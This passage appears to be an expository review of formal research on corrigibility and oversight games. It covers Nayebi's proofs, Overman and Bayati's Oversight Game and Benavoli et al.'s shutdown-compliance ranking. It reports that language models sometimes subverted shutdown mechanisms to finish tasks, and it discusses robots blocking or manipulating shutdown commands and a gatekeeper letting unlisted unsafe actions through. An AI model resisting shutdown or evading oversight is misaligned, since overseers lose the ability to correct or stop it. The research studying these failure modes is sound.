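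Nayebi proves that in a single-step game, a robot following any optimal policy waits for approval whenever it can, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task. The proof assumes that task utility has a known limit and that the weights on these goals are far enough apart. It does not depend on how confident the robot is or how often the human errs, so it also covers fully updated robots and partially observable games.

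The assistant waits because it gets points for waiting, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. It will also wait for a toddler's approval. Always waiting lowers the payoff in the file-deletion game, although an assistant that can send messages could avoid this loss by telling the human which code it has.

An assistant that always waits for approval can still do harm if the human approves harmful actions, and Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. To show that the human benefits on average, he also assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutting down at once isn't harmful on average.

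In practice, the assistant would have to learn the five scores from data. For a single step, Nayebi shows that the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The result for many steps is much weaker. It requires the safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights, to be larger than

2Bₘₐₓγ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and Bₘₐₓ is the first four weights plus the weighted limit on task utility. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while Bₘₐₓ is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the assistant must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The limit on the failure probability also grows very quickly with the number of steps. If γ is 0.1, it includes a factor of about 1.1 billion after only ten steps, so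 the errors would have to be minute for it to mean anything.

Adding these scores to the assistant's payoff makes that payoff differ from the human's reward, as the bonus for using the straight code did in the button game. The assistant defers because of its own payoff and doesn't need to think of the human as a teammate. One advantage is that it continues to defer even if its estimate of what she wants is wrong, provided that the deference score is right.

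### Choosing when to ask and when to oversee

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, keep a common payoff but change the decisions that the players make. They start with a trained AI agent that they don't alter. At each step it proposes an action, and a separate policy, which I will call the gatekeeper in this example only

The gatekeeper chooses whether to carry out the action ("play") or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the gatekeeper asks and she oversees.

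The main theorem says that if the gatekeeper switches from asking to playing in one situation and gains by it, the human doesn't lose. It rests on two assumptions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that whenever one player changes policy alone, that player's gain or loss equals the change in a single shared quantity, Φ. And any part of the human's payoff that Φ leaves out must not fall when the gatekeeper asks her less often. The proof is then short:

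1. The gatekeeper gains by playing, so Φ rises or stays the same.
2. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the part that Φ leaves out.
3. Neither change is negative, so she doesn't lose.

When the human and the robot share a payoff, both assumptions hold automatically, and the theorem shows only that whatever raises one's payoff raises the other's. It doesn't protect the human if that payoff is wrong.

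Overman and Bayati use a common payoff that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. They prove that if a completely safe pair of policies exists, then there is a safe pair with the least oversight of any safe pair, and neither player can improve on it alone without making it unsafe. If each correction also loses at most ε on the original task, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ).

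This game gives team reasoning some work to do. Suppose the agent is about to do something unsafe, with a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, the values in one of their experiments. Looking at this step alone, the common payoffs are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Gatekeeper asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

This is a Hi-Lo game. In the better equilibrium the robot asks and the human oversees, but it is also an equilibrium for the robot to play and the human to trust it, because neither can prevent the accident alone. A robot that reasons as a team member will ask, and one that reasons as an individual will also ask whenever it thinks the probability that the human is overseeing is above 0.2 per cent, so in practice the two will rarely differ.

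The players found the good equilibrium in that experiment, where an agent trained to cross a grid without lava had to cross one with lava. The simulated human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players ended up intervening about 28 per cent of the time. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock. One of the models played the human, so we don't yet know whether people would learn to coordinate this way.

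The gatekeeper stays mostly open to correction even when it is confident about what the human wants, because it asks the human in order to avoid a penalty that the designers specified. But if the designers forget to list an action as unsafe, the gatekeeper has no reason to ask about it, and the human can't stop that action.

### Incomplete preferences and commands that come first

The December 2025 proposal by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon starts from a different source of error. People often can't say which of two options they prefer, but the systems that learn from them usually make them choose. Suppose a hotel scores 3 for comfort and −2 for price compared with staying at home. If Alice gives comfort a weight of w and price a weight of 1 − w, the hotel is worth 3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2, so she wants it when w is above 0.4. If her weight varies around 0.4, she will accept the hotel on some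 days and refuse it on others. She looks irrational to Rob, and if Rob is certain of her preferences, it will stop deferring to her.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human answer that she can't compare two options. Her preferences can then be incomplete, and the robot learns a separate utility for each thing she cares about. They prove that if she is rational in this wider sense, which allows for incomparable options, no other option is better for the robot than deferring, whether or not it is certain what she wants. If she also makes mistakes and the robot is certain, deferring is always worse than some alternative.

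The guarantee that no other option is better doesn't mean that the chosen option is better than the others. Staying at home scores 0 on both counts, while booking the hotel scores 3 and −2, so neither option is better. If Alice can't compare them, she stays at home. Benavoli and colleagues assume that an undecided robot likewise takes no action. Without that assumption, the robot could pick any option that has no better alternative, so it could book the hotel without asking.

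For shutdown itself they use a ranking, as Nayebi does. The human sends a command to shut down or to stay on, and the robot gets a bonus for complying. They first show that if her preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, the robot can respect both commands in every task only if the bonus depends on which command she gave. But any finite bonus can be too small. If it is 100 and each task is worth up to 30, a robot with four tasks left could gain 120 by ignoring a shutdown command. So they rank options by compliance first, and by the task only when compliance is equal, which means no number of tasks can outweigh the command.

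They would build this ranking into the robot instead of having the robot learn it. If the training data didn't record which command the human had given, the robot would learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common, and might try to cause that outcome. They also cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

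The proof takes the human's command as given, which leaves it open to Carey's objection. A robot that complies gets the same top score whichever command it receives, so which command it would rather receive depends on the task. If stopping the human from sending the shutdown command would let it get more done, it would have a reason to stop her. Nayebi's separate score for switch access addresses this problem. Benavoli and colleagues leave the effects of time for future work, but mention that a robot might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.
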